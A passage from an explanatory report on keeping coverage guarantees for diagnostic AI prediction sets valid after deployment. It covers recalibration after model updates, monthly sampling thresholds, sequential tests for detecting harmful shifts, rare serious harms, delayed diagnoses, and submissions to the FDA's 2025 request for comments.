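Reweighting can correct for new patients but not for a new model, because the calibration scores came from the old one. Even a more accurate model can reduce coverage. Suppose the chest pain system's original model ranks the correct diagnosis first in 75% of cases and includes it lower in the set in another 15%, for a total of 90%. The supplier then releases a model that ranks the correct diagnosis first in 85% of cases. But the new model is more confident when it is wrong, and the old cut-off admits the correct diagnosis in only another 2% of cases, so coverage falls to 87%.

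A new prompt can also change the probabilities, as can a new retrieval source (the documents that the software searches and shows to the model before it answers). Shrestha and Kim's experiment on X-ray reports showed that two models can need very different cut-offs for the same task. After any such change, the old guarantee no longer applies to the system, even if coverage has not fallen.

Version locking would keep everything that affects the scores fixed, including the model, the prompt, the settings and the document collection. If another company hosts the model, the contract would have to specify an exact version and require enough notice before its withdrawal for the manufacturer to recalibrate. A locked document collection will eventually lead the system to give outdated advice, so the manufacturer would need to update the documents on a schedule and recalibrate each time.

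A supplier may still change a model without telling anyone. The manufacturer could check for this by running a daily version of the auditor's repeated questions. If the probabilities changed, the software could stop showing prediction sets until someone had investigated. A sudden drop in average set size would be another warning, and the manufacturer could detect it without knowing the correct diagnoses.

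Recalibration takes fairly little work if the manufacturer has kept its labelled cases, and a regulator could authorise it in advance through a change control plan. The stored cases become less useful over time because medical practice changes, the supplier may have trained its next model on them, and a manufacturer that uses the same test cases for every update will gradually fit its system to them. Each recalibration therefore needs some new cases.

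The American College of Radiology (2025) recommended similar steps for imaging AI in its reply to the FDA. Hospitals would reassess each new model version and record it in the monitoring database, so reviewers could link a change in performance to an update. Hospitals would also retest the model after other changes, such as new scanners, imaging protocols or patient populations.

### Checking 200 cases a month

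Patients change even if the system does not, so somebody has to keep measuring coverage. Suppose clinicians establish the correct diagnosis for 200 randomly chosen cases a month, and the company claims 95% coverage. They would expect ten misses. The hospital has to decide how many should trigger an alarm:

| Alarm at | False alarm in a month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance per month of catching a fall to 90% | Chance per month of catching a fall to 93% |
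|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 misses | 4.4% | 42% | 86% | 33% |
| 18 misses | 1.2% | 14% | 72% | 16% |
| 20 misses | 0.3% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

With an alarm at 16, a false alarm is unlikely in any single month, but the hospital has an 80% chance of at least one over three years. Staff who have investigated a false alarm may take the next alarm less seriously. Raising the limit to 20 prevents nearly all false alarms, but the check then often takes two months or more to detect a fall in coverage to 90%. If the system is used on 10,000 patients a month, each month of delay means 500 extra misses.

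The false alarm figures assume that true coverage is exactly 95%. If it is 97%, an alarm set at 16 misses will go off falsely in fewer than one month in 1,000. A company that builds in a safety margin before release will therefore have fewer false alarms afterwards.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Clinicians may want to check the count after every case instead of waiting until the end of the month, but using an ordinary statistical test each time makes false alarms much more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with a test whose false alarm rate was 10% for a single look but quickly rose above that under constant checking.

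A sequential test avoids the problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm at any time, however often people look. A simple version works like a bet against the company's claim. The hospital starts with an imaginary £1. It doubles the money after every miss and multiplies it by 18/19 after every hit. If the miss rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times\frac{18}{19}=1,$$

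so the bet is fair and the hospital should not expect to get rich. A result from 1939, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to one in 20. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life. If coverage is 90% from the start, the alarm comes after about 160 cases on average.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a more general test. The company first calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate from labelled cases collected before release. The software then keeps updating a lower bound on the miss rate after release and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, which prevents alarms about changes too small to matter. In one experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and allowed coverage to fall by five points. Only the thickest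 fog consistently triggered the alarm.

A long period of good results can delay the alarm. After a year at 95% coverage, the £1 in the example would have shrunk to almost nothing, and it would take more than ten months at 90% to reach the £20 limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test reaches the limit. A false alarm will eventually happen under this method, so the hospital controls the average time before one instead. To guarantee an average of at least ten years, it would set the limit at £24,000. It would then detect a fall to 90% after about 500 cases, or two and a half months.

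For a hospital that looks at its results only once a month, the simple check with a limit of 20 misses is at least as good as a sequential test. It would take about two months on average to catch the same fall, with about 30 years between false alarms. Sequential tests are more useful when diagnoses arrive irregularly or several people watch the results.

Some changes in the patients are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis might be easier to predict in younger patients, whereas older patients or a new microbe could make the predictions unsafe. The method reweights the calibration set as the mix of patients changes, and raises an alarm only if the results still don't fit. A second test checks only the patients' records for changes. If the main alarm goes off but the second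 test finds no change, the link between records and diagnoses has probably changed.

On data from a US survey of medical spending, the method detected a harmful change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the sequential test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. But with versions of both that control the time between false alarms, the averages were 102 and 111. The experiments used tables of numbers and small images, not language models. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their main theorem, because earlier versions of the paper left out a necessary assumption. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments, but a regulator should have someone check the proof behind any monitoring method it accepts.

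### Misses that cause serious harm

Most misses do little damage, because the doctor finds the right diagnosis anyway or the condition is mild. Suppose one case in 2,000 involves a miss that seriously harms the patient. Among 10,000 patients a month, that is five people. A random monthly sample of 200 cases will include at least one of them in only about 10% of months.

If a model update triples the rate of serious harm, the number of people harmed will rise from 5 to 15 a month. The monthly sample will still include none of them 74% of the time, and the overall miss rate will rise only from 5% to 5.1%. A full year of samples with no serious cases would show only that the rate was probably below one in 800.

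Starting from patients with dangerous diagnoses works better than sampling at random. If one patient in 50 has a pulmonary embolism, a random sample of 200 contains about four cases, but the hospital's 10,000 patients include about 200. Clinicians could review all 200 and count how many prediction sets omitted embolism, although this only works for embolisms that were eventually found. The American College of Radiology's recommended measures include miss rates for urgent findings such as embolism.

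Adverse-event reports can also reveal rare harms, since they can come from any patient. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association complains that the reporting system's only categories are malfunction, injury and death. It suggests adding information about the algorithm's stability and about differences between the training data and the patients.

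Those additions would help investigators, but the reports would still not include the number of patients the software was used on. Twelve reports of missed embolisms could come from 10,000 patients or ten million, and twice as many reports the next year might only mean that twice as many hospitals had bought the product. Reporting is also incomplete, because a doctor has to discover the miss and connect it with the software. A regulator could require companies to report how many prediction sets their software returned, which is easy to log. Dividing the number of reports by that total would give a minimum rate of harm, but it would not measure coverage.

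### When the correct answer arrives late or never

The 200-case check depends on clinicians finding out what was wrong with every patient. Suppose they succeed for 140 of the 200 and find seven misses. Coverage among those patients is 95%, but coverage in the whole sample could be anywhere from 66.5%, if the other 60 were all misses, to 96.5%, if none were. Those 60 patients are unlikely to be typical, since some felt better and never came back, while others felt worse and went to a different hospital.

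Treatment can also obscure the correct diagnosis. If a prediction set includes bacterial pneumonia, the doctor may prescribe antibiotics. If the patient then recovers, nobody has a reason to investigate further, even though the illness might have been a viral infection that would have cleared up anyway.

The American College of Radiology runs a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' final reports. This comparison is practical on a large scale, but a report is not an independent reference standard if the radiologist saw the AI's result first, because that result may have influenced the report. The college notes that some outputs, such as risk scores, can be confirmed only by following patients over time.

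A sequential test is still valid when diagnoses arrive late, and Podkopaev and Ramdas designed theirs to handle such delays. But it can't raise an alarm until the diagnoses arrive. If they take six weeks, the hospital will go on using a faulty system for at least that long.

Some researchers try to monitor models with fewer confirmed diagnoses or none. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes an alarm that uses only the inputs, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions from an auxiliary model. These methods could give an early warning when a hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients. They are much less likely to detect that the same symptoms now have a different cause, and an auxiliary model may make the same mistakes as the main model. They can help a hospital decide when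 to review more cases, but a coverage claim still needs confirmed diagnoses.

### What the FDA asked and what it heard

The FDA published its request on 30 September 2025 and took comments until 1 December. The request was neither draft nor final guidance. The agency wrote that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments", and it particularly asked about methods already in wide clinical use.

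It asked six groups of questions:

- which measures of safety and performance people use, and over what period
- which tools they use, and how they balance automatic checks with human review
- where the data come from, and how people deal with gaps in them
- what triggers a closer look, and how people define and respond to a decline
- how users' behaviour affects performance over time
- what barriers and incentives people have encountered

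According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the industry associations AdvaMed and MDMA and the manufacturer Olympus argued that existing quality management rules are enough. These rules already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct problems. A monthly coverage check could fit within them, but complaints are a poor substitute for that check, because a doctor who never learns the right diagnosis won't know that the model missed it.

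The American Hospital Association wanted standards that make vendors responsible for their products' continuing performance, with more monitoring for riskier devices. It warned that rural and other small hospitals may lack the staff to do this monitoring themselves. The American College of Radiology described a local trial period of three to six months, similar in purpose to a laboratory's checks on a new test. A hospital first runs the model on cases with known answers, then on a limited number of current patients, before releasing it to everyone. If performance later declines, the hospital can return to an earlier version or suspend access. The college also asked the FDA to count participation in registries such as its own towards manufacturers' monitoring duties.

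The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) proposed monitoring closer to how regulators monitor medicines, with set triggers for retesting and pooled reports from many institutions. None of the three organisations proposed a sample size or an acceptable rate of false alarms in its letter, and the FDA did not ask for either.

Small hospitals could manage the 200-case check by pooling their cases. Twenty of them could review ten cases each, and together they would have a good chance of catching a model update that reduced coverage everywhere. But they would probably miss a problem at a single site. If coverage fell to 80% at one of the 20, the pooled figure would drop only from 95% to 94.25%.
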